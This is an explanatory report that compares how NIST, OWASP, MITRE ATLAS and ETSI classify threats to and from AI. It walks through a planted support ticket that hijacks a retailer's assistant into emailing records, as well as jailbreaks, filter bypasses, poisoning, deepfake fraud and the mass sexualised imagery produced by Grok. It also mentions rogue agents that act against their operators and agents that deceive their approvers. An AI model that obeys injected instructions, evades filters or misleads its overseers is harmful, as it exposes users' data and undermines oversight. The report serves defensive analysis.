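Some entries don't need an attacker, unlike those in NIST's taxonomy. Misinformation is one, and the entry for rogue agents includes agents that act on their own against their operators' wishes. The agents list also includes human-agent trust exploitation, in which an agent's confident, polished explanation deceives a human operator into approving a harmful action.

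*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the agents list as the work of hundreds of contributors, with a review board that included Vassilev of NIST. This announcement calls the risks "not theoretical" but names an incident for only six of the ten. It names none for identity and privilege abuse, insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures or human-agent trust exploitation.

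Ranked lists leave out a lot. Neither list includes evasion of a bank's face-matching model, because neither covers predictive AI that isn't built on a language model. Model theft has no entry of its own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP treats copying a model through queries as one consequence of unbounded consumption. The numbers follow the ranking, so their meanings can change between editions. "LLM06" meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition, so an incident report that gives the number without the year is ambiguous.

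### By the attacker's steps

MITRE's ATLAS has the same structure as its ATT&CK catalogue, which describes how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at one step, such as gathering information about a target or stealing data from it. A technique is a method of achieving that, and some techniques have more specific sub-techniques. ATLAS also contains mitigations, which are countermeasures, and case studies that trace an attack from one technique to the next.

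MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics in its July 2026 data for ATLAS, 14 of which link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are specific to AI. AI Model Access means getting some degree of access to a model, from sending it queries to knowing its internal workings. AI Attack Staging means preparing an attack on the model, for example by training a stand-in model to practise on.

ATLAS has drawn on ATT&CK since its early versions. MITRE's release note *October 2021* (2021) also listed 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, but only 30 techniques and 15 case studies. By September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. ATLAS has therefore grown mostly by adding attackers' methods (techniques), while the number of attackers' aims (tactics) has stayed about the same.

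MITRE has since sped up its work on agents. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that a project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase helped to add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now releases ATLAS monthly. ATLAS and ATT&CK can still become inconsistent. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026), but the July data for ATLAS still contained the single tactic.

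A case study can show how one attack prepares for another. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS* describes a 2020 test by Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own systems. The team targeted an internal model that automatically allocated cloud computing resources. They sent it enough queries to build a working copy, looked for inputs that the copy handled badly, and used them to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. In NIST's terms, the team used model extraction to make an evasion attack possible.

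Because ATLAS follows an attacker's steps, it also includes steps that have nothing to do with machine learning. It has entries for extracting stored passwords from an operating system and for controlling a computer remotely, both conventional hacking by NIST's definition. Since October 2025 it has also had an entry for generating deepfakes, which can be one step in an attack on a person or a machine.

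Each technique has a maturity label that shows how strong the evidence for it is. "Feasible" means the technique has been shown to work in a research or academic setting, and "Demonstrated" and "Realized" indicate progressively stronger evidence. Users can filter techniques by label, so a company with little time can start with attacks that have moved beyond the laboratory. The labels don't measure how common an attack is or how much damage it does.

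### The planted ticket in all three

The table below divides the attack on the retailer into steps and gives the closest entries in each scheme. Entries that start with LLM come from the 2026 list for language-model applications, and those that start with ASI come from the list for agents.

| Step | OWASP AI Exchange | OWASP Top 10 lists | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker learns that the assistant reads support tickets | None | None | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets |
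| The attacker submits the ticket and the system indexes it | Indirect prompt injection | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application; RAG Poisoning |
| The assistant obeys the ticket | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection (LLM01); agent goal hijack (ASI01) | LLM Prompt Injection |
| The assistant retrieves records that the employee may not see | Disclosure in output | Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02); vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM09) | RAG Databases |
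| The assistant emails the records to the attacker | No separate entry | Excessive agency (LLM03); tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

"RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation. The second step belongs under ASI06 (memory and context poisoning) because that category includes poisoning retrieval stores, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*.

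Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrate agent goal hijack with a similar attack, EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made AI assistants leak data without their users noticing. The ATLAS case studies include Morris II, a worm that researchers built to show that such an attack could work. According to a tutorial by BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, Morris II targets email assistants that use retrieval. The attacker hides an instruction in content that the assistant later retrieves, and the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

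The AI Exchange is most useful to the retailer's designers. Its section on agents uses the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the three things an attacker needs to steal data through an assistant: a way to get text into the model's input, a model with access to sensitive data, and a way for the model to send data out. The retailer's assistant provided all three through public tickets, customer records and email. Removing any one would have stopped the leak, even if the model still couldn't distinguish a ticket from an instruction. The retailer could index public tickets separately, restrict each search to documents that the employee may read, or require a person to approve emails to outside addresses.

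The Top 10 lists give the retailer's managers a reason to spend money on defending against attacks like this one, because it involves the three highest-ranked risks for language-model applications and the two highest-ranked for agents. But the lists don't show the order in which the failures happened, and someone who knew only that the incident was classified as "LLM02" couldn't tell whether an attacker was involved.

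ATLAS helps most with investigation because it gives staff specific traces to look for, such as other tickets from the same sender. PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, places RAG Poisoning under the tactic of Persistence, meaning that the attacker keeps a foothold. This is useful to know because the ticket stays in the store after the first leak and can cause another whenever a search returns it. The AI Exchange adds that deleting the original may not be enough, because indexed fragments and saved answers can survive.

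Tracing several incidents in this way can show which steps they have in common. MITRE (2026) did this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks without continuous human oversight. It mapped attackers' behaviour to ATLAS, diagrammed the sequence of each attack and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. A defence against one of these techniques should interrupt more than one kind of attack.

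The schemes differ on how to classify the hijacking of an agent's goal. The OWASP agents list ranks it as the most serious risk. The AI Exchange gives it no entry and treats it as an impact of prompt injection and related methods. The AI Exchange's approach avoids counting one attack twice and directs engineers to how the attacker got in. The agents list better conveys that a hijacked agent can keep working towards the attacker's ends through many actions, whereas a hijacked chatbot may give only one bad answer. Anyone adding up threats from both guides should count the hijacking and the injection that caused it as one attack.

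### Checking the categories against incidents

Earlier editions of OWASP's list for language-model applications relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, OWASP combined a practitioner vote, which counted for three-quarters of the final ranking, with incident records, which counted for one-quarter. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the project gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the classifiers the project built to sort them.

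Practitioners voted prompt injection the most serious risk, but it would have missed the top ten if the ranking had used only incidents. OWASP calls this a "defense effect" and argues that companies work hard to prevent prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that successful attacks are rare or that the databases miss them. Vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in products, so an attack that used a planted ticket at one retailer might never appear in them. The count also depends on how the classifiers sort an attack that fits several entries. For example, they could reasonably have filed the retailer's case under sensitive information disclosure.

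The weights alone may not explain why prompt injection stayed first. Suppose OWASP had simply averaged each risk's two ranks. Prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incident data, would have scored at least

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5.

A risk that came second in both the vote and the incident data would have scored 2 and finished ahead of it. Sensitive information disclosure was probably such a risk, since it finished second overall and Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on it. OWASP may have combined something other than ranks, such as vote totals and incident counts, or it may have given the argument about defences more weight than the arithmetic.

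Misinformation showed the opposite pattern and the widest gap. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data. OWASP concludes that practitioners underestimate it, because a model's false statement can now lead an agent to take a harmful action, not just mislead a reader. The choice of sources may also have widened the gap, since a database of AI harms is likely to contain many false statements. Misinformation moved up only two places, to seventh.

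In an appendix to the 2026 edition, OWASP also maps its ten risks to nine frameworks, including ATLAS, ATT&CK and the list for agents. It specifies which version of each it used, so that a mapping doesn't go wrong unnoticed when a publisher renames or renumbers an entry. The nine include two NIST documents on managing AI risk but not the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, so readers have to connect LLM01 to NISTAML.018 themselves.

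Publishers can agree on the facts of an incident and still classify it differently. According to the website Claw Times, OWASP's review of the first quarter of 2026 mapped eight incidents to both of its lists, using the 2025 edition of the list for language-model applications. In one incident, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to help them find and exploit weaknesses in the systems of Mexican government agencies, exposing about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. OWASP classified this as excessive agency, sensitive information disclosure and tool misuse. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, MITRE included what appears to be the same breach in ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional intrusions.

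Excessive agency usually describes an application whose developers gave it too much power over their own systems or their users' data. In the Mexican case, the attackers were the model's users, and they broke into agencies' computers with its help. ATT&CK suits the incident better if a classification of threats to AI should cover only attacks on AI systems, but OWASP's choice makes sense if the classification should also cover harm that people do with those systems.

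## How security guidance for AI draws its scope

Whether the Mexican breach belongs in a classification of threats to AI depends on what the classification is meant to cover. Most security documents define this near the beginning, in a scope statement that lists the relevant systems, attackers and harms. These statements often don't mention deepfakes, so readers have to decide from general wording whether a cloned face counts, and the same reader can reach opposite conclusions from two documents about "AI security".

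### Securing AI, resisting it and defending with it

ETSI set up a working group on securing AI in 2019. According to Digital Watch's *ETSI establishes specification group on securing AI*, the group had three areas of work: protecting AI systems from attack, "mitigating against AI" where AI is itself a source of risk (for example, by making a conventional attack more effective), and using AI to improve security measures. The group also planned an "AI Threat Ontology" to establish what counts as an AI threat. This was a sensible place to start, because "AI threat" can mean either a threat to an AI system or a threat from one.

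Defending against the finance director's cloned face can fall into any of the three areas. Protecting the bank's face-matching model is securing AI. Training the clerk to distrust urgent video calls is defence against AI. Installing software that looks for signs of synthetic video is defence with AI. The areas overlap because the attack on the bank's model uses AI, and a fraudster could also try to fool the detection software.

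NIST now uses nearly the same division. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, apply NIST's general framework for managing cyber risk to AI. Their preliminary draft has three "focus areas":

- Secure covers AI systems, their supply chains, and the data and other systems they rely on.
- Defend covers the use of AI in cyber defence, such as sorting real threats from false alarms.
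- Thwart covers resilience against attacks that adversaries make with AI.

The names are easy to confuse, because defending *against* AI comes under Thwart and not under Defend.

The draft considers each outcome in NIST's framework from all three angles. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), a set of slides from April, gives the example of an organisation managing the identities and credentials of its authorised users, services and hardware. Under Secure, AI systems may need their own identities so that staff can trace what each one did. Under Defend, AI can flag unusual logins that older rules might miss. Under Thwart, the slides recommend only standard cybersecurity practices, but note that AI will make credentials easier for attackers to get.

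Megas and colleagues leave "AI" undefined so that the profile will stay useful as the field changes. Their examples of AI systems include search engines and expert systems as well as language models. They do, however, limit the profile to cybersecurity concerns. A fake video that humiliates a private person would therefore probably fall outside it. The call to the clerk probably falls inside, under Thwart, because the draft covers attacks that target personnel and includes AI-written malicious emails as an example.

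The profile is unfinished. Public comments on the preliminary draft closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release an "initial public draft" during the year. In late April, NIST was still consulting on basic matters such as how to rank the outcomes. Its roadmap still included the initial public draft, a third public workshop and possibly a second public draft before the final version.

### Four ways to qualify

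The three areas map the subject, but each document still needs criteria for which threats to include. At least four are in use, often in combination. A threat may qualify because its target is an AI system, because the attacker uses AI, because AI has made the threat new, or because the document's readers can do something about it. The two frauds compare as follows.

| Criterion | Identity check at the bank | Video call to the clerk |
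|---|---|---|
| The target is an AI system | Yes, the face-matching model | No, the clerk and the payment procedure |
| The means is AI | Yes | Yes |
| The threat is new with AI | Partly, since people also fool face recognition with masks | Partly, since impersonation is old but live imitation of a face is recent |
| The reader can control it | Yes, for whoever builds or runs the check | Yes, for whoever sets the payment procedure |

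### Threats to AI systems

OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter* uses the first criterion, limiting the guide to "the security OF AI" and "threats TO AI systems" (capitals in the original). It adds that some of these threats change how an AI system behaves and so indirectly create threats *by* AI.

Whether the AI Exchange covers an attack depends on how the attacker carries it out, not on the harm it causes. If an attacker plants an instruction that makes a retailer's assistant send fraudulent emails to customers, the customers face a threat by AI, and the guide covers it because the attacker first had to subvert the assistant. The guide wouldn't cover the attack if the attacker had written the same emails with an ordinary chatbot, even though the customers would be no better off.

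Whether a deepfake counts as an attack on an AI system also depends on how the victim checks identity. If the bank replaced its face-matching model with an employee who compared the video with the photograph on file, the same fraud would no longer be an attack on an AI system. This distinction makes more sense to engineers, who can retrain or test a model but need quite different measures to protect an employee from deception, than to the bank's fraud department, which may find it arbitrary.

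The EU AI Act applies a similar criterion in Article 15, which requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. To meet the cybersecurity requirement, they must resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The robustness requirement also covers errors and faults that involve no attacker, which NIST's taxonomy leaves out.

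Article 15 is narrower than the AI Exchange because it applies only to high-risk systems. The act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, but excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that a person is who they claim to be. The bank's identity check seems to fit that exclusion. If so, Article 15 would not require it to resist cloned faces, even though the check is an AI system and the fraudster attacks it directly.

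The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18282, to turn the article's cybersecurity requirements into technical specifications. It also focuses on how to protect an AI system. The act deals with deepfakes separately, in Article 50, mainly by requiring disclosure that content is artificial.

OWASP wants the AI Exchange to contribute to the AI Act and to ISO/IEC 27090, an international standards project on AI security. If it does, the charter's scope will influence documents that carry more authority than a volunteer guide.

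Alongside the Cyber AI Profile, NIST is writing a series of "control overlays" that deal only with threats of this kind. They adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to AI systems, with separate volumes planned on predictive AI, generative AI, agents and secure development. The predictive AI volume draws on the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues to identify the relevant attacks, so it may also lack controls for anything that taxonomy excludes.

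### Attacks made with AI

Thwart is defined by the second criterion, the attacker's means, so the target can be a database, an employee or another AI system. Megas and colleagues expect AI to help attackers find weaknesses, move faster, and steal or tamper with data, and to help people carry out attacks they previously lacked the skill for. They distinguish AI-enabled attacks from others by their speed and scale, how easily adversaries can launch them, and AI's ability to adapt and optimise.

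This criterion includes the video call, which a document about threats to AI systems leaves out. It also reflects the way many organisations encounter AI. Criminals can use a cloned face to call clerks at a company that has no AI systems of its own to secure.

The victim often can't tell whether an attack used AI. The clerk may not know whether the caller was synthetic, a skilled impersonator or a replayed recording. Megas and colleagues expect many AI-enabled attacks to go undetected until defenders better understand how adversaries use AI. An organisation that tries to count such attacks, or to assign them to a special team, first has to establish that AI was used, and that may never become clear.

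The caller's means may also make little difference to the defence. A rule that staff must ring back on a known number before making any urgent transfer works against all three kinds of caller. AI matters more when the company estimates how often such calls will come and how convincing they will be. That estimate can justify spending more on an old safeguard. NIST takes roughly this approach in its slides, where it recommends standard practices against credential theft.

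A scope based only on means also tends to grow. Criminals now use AI for routine tasks such as translating messages, writing code and researching their targets. If any use of AI in preparing an attack put that attack in scope, nearly every phishing email might qualify, and guidance on AI-enabled attacks would become guidance on cybersecurity in general.

### What counts as new

The third criterion keeps guidance short by leaving familiar problems to existing documents. ETSI's problem statement covers only challenges to confidentiality, integrity and availability that are specific to machine learning. OWASP applies the criterion less strictly. Under its charter, the AI Exchange also explains how to adapt generic activities such as risk analysis.

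ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) justifies a separate standard on the grounds that AI differs from traditional software, and gives data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as examples. Yet many of its provisions are familiar from ordinary software security, such as requirements to keep an inventory of assets, limit permissions and publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities. In its slides on the control overlays, NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for any software. A document covering only the new controls would therefore be short, but it would not be enough to secure a system.

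"New" can mean new in kind or in degree. Poisoning is new in kind, because software that doesn't learn from data has no training data to poison. Deepfakes are mostly new in degree, since people forged photographs and imitated voices long before generative AI, though doing so took more time or talent.

ETSI's *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026) includes harms that generative AI has worsened but did not create. Its main chapter covers seven kinds of harm, including prompt injection, phishing and deepfakes. According to the chapter's introduction, people could carry out all of them without generative AI, but the technology has greatly increased their scale and reduced the time they take. That is true of phishing and deepfakes, but it can't be true of prompt injection, which requires a language model, or of hallucinations, the false statements that such models produce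 by mistake.

AI can make a familiar kind of threat severe enough to defeat a defence. Suppose a bank's fraud team can manually review 50 suspicious identity checks a day. The team can review every fake video if forgers produce 10 a day, but only 5% of them if generative AI lets the forgers produce 1,000. The videos are not of a new kind, so guidance that covered only new kinds of threat would exclude this problem.

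Novelty can also determine how much emphasis a document gives to the threats it covers. In April, NIST presented participants with four options for prioritising outcomes in the Cyber AI Profile: rank each outcome by how much its AI-specific considerations differ from traditional ones, refine the existing three levels of priority, add a fourth level for activities that organisations should address first, or drop the ranking. Ranking by novelty would show experienced security staff what they don't already know. But it could also mislead them about urgency, since a company might lose millions to a fraudster using a deepfake of a director, even if a traditional safeguard would be enough to prevent the loss.

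### What the reader can control

It makes practical sense for documents that set requirements to leave some threats out, because somebody has to be able to meet the requirements. ETSI's baseline standard names the groups primarily responsible for almost every principle. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators deploy and maintain it, and data custodians control permissions and the integrity of the data. ETSI does not intend the standard for academics who build systems purely for research and will never deploy them.

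None of these groups can control the software a stranger uses to clone a face. But a bank that runs a face-matching model is a system operator, and the standard requires operators and developers to ensure their systems withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. A deepfake shown to the bank's model fits this definition, although the word "deepfake" does not appear in the standard.

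A threat that one document's readers can control may be outside the control of another's. The Cyber AI Profile is for any organisation that wants to defend itself against AI-enabled attacks, and such an organisation can change its payment procedure. The November 2026 draft of NIST's attack taxonomy is for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems, few of whom decide how a finance department approves transfers.

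When one company builds a model and another deploys it, ETSI's baseline standard requires developers to tell the system operators about any threat they find but can't resolve. The operators must then tell the end users. A threat therefore stays in scope even if the developers can do nothing about it except warn the operators.

NIST has found less agreement about who should act after an AI incident. In November 2026 it published a report on its workshop on the subject, which more than 400 people attended. NIST lists the coordination and responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarification. It also plans to update its general incident response guidelines and explore new resources for model developers.

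The finance director, whose face the fraudster copied, controls neither the bank's model nor the company's payment procedure. ETSI's baseline standard has a category called "affected entities", for people and technologies that may never use an AI system but still have some connection to it. The definition is confusing because it describes them as "not directly affected" by AI systems. Under the standard, developers and system operators should support these people during and after a security incident. If the bank's model accepted the cloned face, the director could plausibly ask the bank for this support. The director would have nobody to ask for it after the video call, because the company wasn't operating an AI system.

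### ETSI's changing boundary

ETSI has published on these topics for several years, and a technical committee has since taken over from the working group. Its documents differ in where they place deepfakes, even though the same committee is responsible for them.

ETSI's problem statement describes securing AI as ensuring the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems throughout their life cycle. It lists four types of attack: poisoning, evasion, backdoors and reverse engineering. A separate chapter on "misuse of AI" covers using data for purposes other than those agreed and using an algorithm for a purpose its makers didn't intend. Its example is someone using a speech-generation system to attack a voice-based identity check.

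This event involves two AI systems. The speech generator works properly and the attacker misuses it, while the identity check is the target of an attack. ETSI classifies the event from the generator's side. From the identity check's side, it would be an evasion attack, which belongs in the previous chapter. The distinction between attacks and misuse therefore works for a single system, but an incident in which an attacker uses one system to deceive another can be both.

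The next chapter of the problem statement makes the boundary even less clear. It includes deepfakes as one of six entries, although its introduction describes the subject as real-world attacks "observed on AI systems".

| Entry | Role of AI in ETSI's account | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ad-blockers | Target, though advertisers also use machine learning to evade them | Researchers' analysis of attacks on ad classifiers |
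| Malware obfuscation | Target, as a detector | Researchers' test of a new detector on almost 70,000 samples |
| Deepfakes | Tool | General statement that people have used them for hoaxes, fake news and fraud |
| Handwriting reproduction | Tool | A university research system |
| Human voice | Tool | A research paper on generating audio |
| Fake conversation | Tool | A start-up's chatbot that imitated television characters |

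Only the first two entries are mainly about attacks on AI systems. The other four each mention attacks on biometric authentication, which would also be attacks on AI systems if the authentication relied on AI. But celebrity fakes and fake news deceive people rather than AI systems. In the entry on handwriting, ETSI repeats the distinction from its chapter on misuse, conceding that "even if such a system is secure, it could be misused". The entries on handwriting, voice and the chatbot mention only possible attacks, not actual ones.

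The chapter's entries are better understood as examples of harm in which AI is the target or a tool. A reader could cite the introduction as evidence that ETSI considers every deepfake an attack on an AI system, but the entries don't support that reading.

ETSI's specialised report on deepfakes avoids the problem because its scope depends on what the attacker makes, whoever or whatever is deceived. The report, published in 2023 as GR SAI 011 and later reissued as TR 104 062, covers the automated manipulation of "multimedia identity representations", meaning the faces, voices and writing styles by which we recognise people. It includes both fraudsters who fool biometric checks to open bank accounts and people who use deepfakes to defame someone or influence public opinion. This scope fits the working group's second area, in which AI is a source of risk.

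The baseline standard covers the first area. It grew out of a voluntary British code of practice, which ETSI turned into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European Standard that December. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The standard sets out 13 principles, from raising awareness of threats to disposing of old models and data. It explicitly covers generative AI, but as something to protect.

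Some of the standard's provisions still bear on synthetic media. Developers have to manage the risks of functions that a system doesn't need, which could include image generation in a product that only uses text. Developers and operators should also tell users which uses they prohibit. Organisations must require all staff to stay aware of the latest "AI-related" security threats, a phrase broad enough to include a deepfake of a director on a video call. A finance clerk might therefore learn about deepfakes because of the standard, although it otherwise has little to offer a finance department.

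ETSI's 2026 report on generative AI has the broadest scope of the four documents because it covers harm *from* generative AI. Its chapter on harms includes attacks on models, attacks made with models, and mistakes that happen without an attacker.

| Harm in ETSI's chapter | Role of the generative model | Is an attacker necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Target | Yes |
| Misinformation | Source of an error, or tool | No |
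| Hallucinations | Source of an error | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | Source of a leak, or target | No |
| Malicious code | Tool | Yes |
| Spam and phishing | Tool | Yes |
| Deepfakes | Tool | Yes |

Evasion is one of the four main attack types in the problem statement, but here it appears only in the discussion of hallucinations. ETSI includes it there because adding crafted noise to an image can also make a model produce a wrong answer. The discussion therefore groups a deliberate attack with accidental errors that have similar results.

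The report also defines deepfakes more broadly than the problem statement does, including audio and, at one point, even text about events that never happened. It sorts the risks by victim and type of loss into psychological, financial and societal harm. A cloned director's request for money would come under financial harm, alongside identity theft and stock-price manipulation. The table's rows and columns don't depend on whether the deceived party is a machine.

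Because its scope is broader, ETSI's report addresses different readers and so calls for different countermeasures. ETSI recommends that developers restrict what their models can generate, that online platforms suspend offending users, and that victims report fake sexual images to services that help to remove them. A platform can take down a video even if the platform had nothing to do with the model that made it. The report's readers can therefore partly control deepfakes that the baseline standard's readers would be unable to control. ETSI acknowledges limits to this control, since harmful images often come from openly available models and circulate on encrypted messaging services.

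When ETSI (2026) announced the baseline standard in January 2026, it said the report on generative AI would be a "domain-specific application" of the standard's principles. The report would focus on deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright, and would contain more prescriptive specifications where necessary. Such a report would have brought deepfakes under the same requirements as poisoning and prompt injection.

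The published report doesn't go through the 13 principles or assign its measures to them. It mentions the baseline standard only in its list of references and in a short history of the British code. Its closing table instead arranges the measures under seven requirements for "trustworthy AI", such as transparency, accountability, and human agency and oversight. The table includes content filters and labels for AI-generated material but doesn't mention deepfakes by name.

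Both the report and the standard recommend human oversight, testing with simulated attacks or independent security testers, and careful records of where training data came from. These measures are fairly easy to match to the principles. Measures aimed specifically at deepfakes, such as removing copies from social media, would be harder to match because the standard is about running an AI system securely, and the copies are on websites run by others.

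The report's history may explain the mismatch. *Polish presidency AI workshop* (Cadzow, 2025), a set of slides by the chair of ETSI's committee, described a report that would explain the harm from generative AI and ways to prevent it. The published scope statement uses almost the same words. The committee had a final draft in November 2025, a month before ETSI adopted the baseline standard. It could have applied the principles, which were already in the earlier technical specification, but it seems to have kept to its original plan.

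An organisation that has its systems assessed against the baseline standard will therefore find no requirement that names deepfakes. ETSI's most recent discussion of deepfakes is in a technical report, which gives advice but sets no requirements.

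## When a user makes a generative model produce harmful media

A generative model is an AI system, so a person who uses one to make a deepfake may be attacking an AI system even before the image reaches a bank or a clerk. NIST classifies this kind of attack as misuse, but the category covers only people who had to defeat a safeguard.

### Why defeating a safeguard counts as an attack

A model that writes a convincing scam email on request is working properly, so the three classic security properties don't explain what went wrong. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the extra category arose because developers had to manage harmful uses of generative models as the models became more capable. Developers began to add technical measures against such uses, which gave attackers a new kind of defense to defeat.

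NIST's full name for the category is "misuse enablement". It covers attacks that deliberately get around the restrictions a model's owner has set, such as instructions in a system prompt or training that teaches the model to refuse certain requests. Doing harm with an unrestricted model therefore falls outside the category, although people would ordinarily call that misuse. The category also doesn't require harm, so it includes a cartoonist who gets past a filter on pictures of politicians to make an innocent parody.

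The NIST classification by Vassilev and colleagues sorts misuse by technique rather than by what the model produces, because developers restrict different things while the techniques for defeating the restrictions are often the same. One technique might get malicious code out of a chatbot and a sexual picture out of an image generator. The classification's index lists prompt injection under misuse but not deepfakes, which are outputs rather than techniques.

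The best-known technique is the jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get around restrictions on the model's output. The attacker is the user, not an outsider like the one who planted a ticket in the retailer's system. The index contains only prompt injection, but Vassilev and colleagues discuss two other routes to misuse. An attacker can train a model further to remove its refusals, which they call fine-tuning circumvention, or poison its training data so that a secret phrase switches the safeguards off. "Prompt injection" is a loose label for jailbreaking because, strictly, it means setting the attacker's text against instructions from someone more trusted, and a model without a system prompt may have no such instructions.

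### One picture made in four ways

Suppose four people each use AI to turn the same holiday photograph of a colleague into the same fake nude picture.

| How the person makes the picture | Restriction defeated | Misuse enablement? | Who could best prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets past a filter on a hosted image service | The filter | Yes | The service, with better filters |
| Asks a hosted service that has no filter against it | None | No | The service, by adding a filter |
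| Removes the safeguards from a downloaded model | The model's refusals | Yes | The developer, before releasing the model |
| Uses a tool built to undress people | None | No | Lawmakers, and companies that host or distribute the tool |

The colleague suffers the same harm in all four cases and may never learn which method the person used. An organisation that helps victims has no reason to treat the cases differently, but an engineer who maintains the filter does, because only the first case reveals a fault in it.

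### Getting past a filter

In 2024, users of Microsoft Designer, an image generator, made sexually explicit pictures of the singer Taylor Swift. The service had filters meant to reject requests for pictures of public figures. According to ETSI's *Understanding and Preventing Harm from Generative AI* (2026), users got around them by slightly changing how they wrote her name.

This is a clear case of misuse enablement, however little skill it took. Under NIST's other dimensions, it was a deployment-stage attack on a generative system. The attackers had only query access and probably knew nothing about how the system worked internally.

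The attack also resembles the spammer's padded message, since both filters checked words the sender could choose freely. If Microsoft's filter was a machine-learning classifier, users evaded one AI system to misuse another. But it may have been only a list of forbidden names, in which case the weakness had nothing to do with machine learning, and NIST normally leaves such weaknesses to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. The incident would still count as misuse enablement, because NIST defines that category by the restriction users get around, not by the kind of weakness they exploit.

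If the service treats the incident as an attack, it can take familiar security measures, such as correcting the filter, searching its logs for similar requests and suspending the accounts responsible. ETSI also recommends output filters, which inspect the finished picture and could have blocked a sexual image however the user had spelled the name. But Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can defeat such filters, and that a filter may make the same mistakes as the model it monitors. According to ETSI, developers also find audio-visual models harder to test than text models, because each request produces more, and more varied, material to analyse.

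A more basic limitation of filters is that the same request can be harmless or malicious. ETSI gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a politician for satire. Sometimes nobody can tell whether a picture is a deepfake until its maker shares it. Any filter will therefore stop some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones, and NIST's category depends on what the filter restricts, not on whether the request is harmful.

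### A service with little to get past

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok has a public account. In late 2025, xAI added a feature that let X's users alter photographs of real people. SpaceDaily reported that users could make it undress the person or put them in a bikini with a simple request. Grok's account then posted the results publicly.

*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times article by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times the 311,762 from the previous nine days. To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one that identified images of women and one that judged whether an image was sexual. People then checked a selection. The reporters' conservative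 estimate was 41%, or 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit watchdog, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and estimated that 65% of all the images from that period, or just over three million, were sexualised. Its figure is higher partly because it included men and children. It also counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Neither estimate measures consent. For instance, a picture Musk shared of himself in a bikini would meet the watchdog's definition.

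The watchdog found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the estimate rests on so few images, chance alone could put the true number anywhere from about 18,500 to 27,500. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports "at least" 23,000 items of child sexual abuse material. The sample doesn't support "at least", and images described as "sexualised" may not all meet the legal definition of such material.

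X had rules against some of this. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that X had warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. But the warning placed no technical restriction on users, so someone who typed a plain request and got the picture had broken X's rules without circumventing anything, and NIST's category doesn't apply. Vergnolle argues that the missing safeguards were no accident and that they "were removed, or never built". She cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

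Some users may still have had to bypass a restriction. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* mentions people on Telegram who exchange tips on generating images. If those tips were ways past a restriction, the incident included both attacks and ordinary use, and nobody could tell from a finished image which had produced it.

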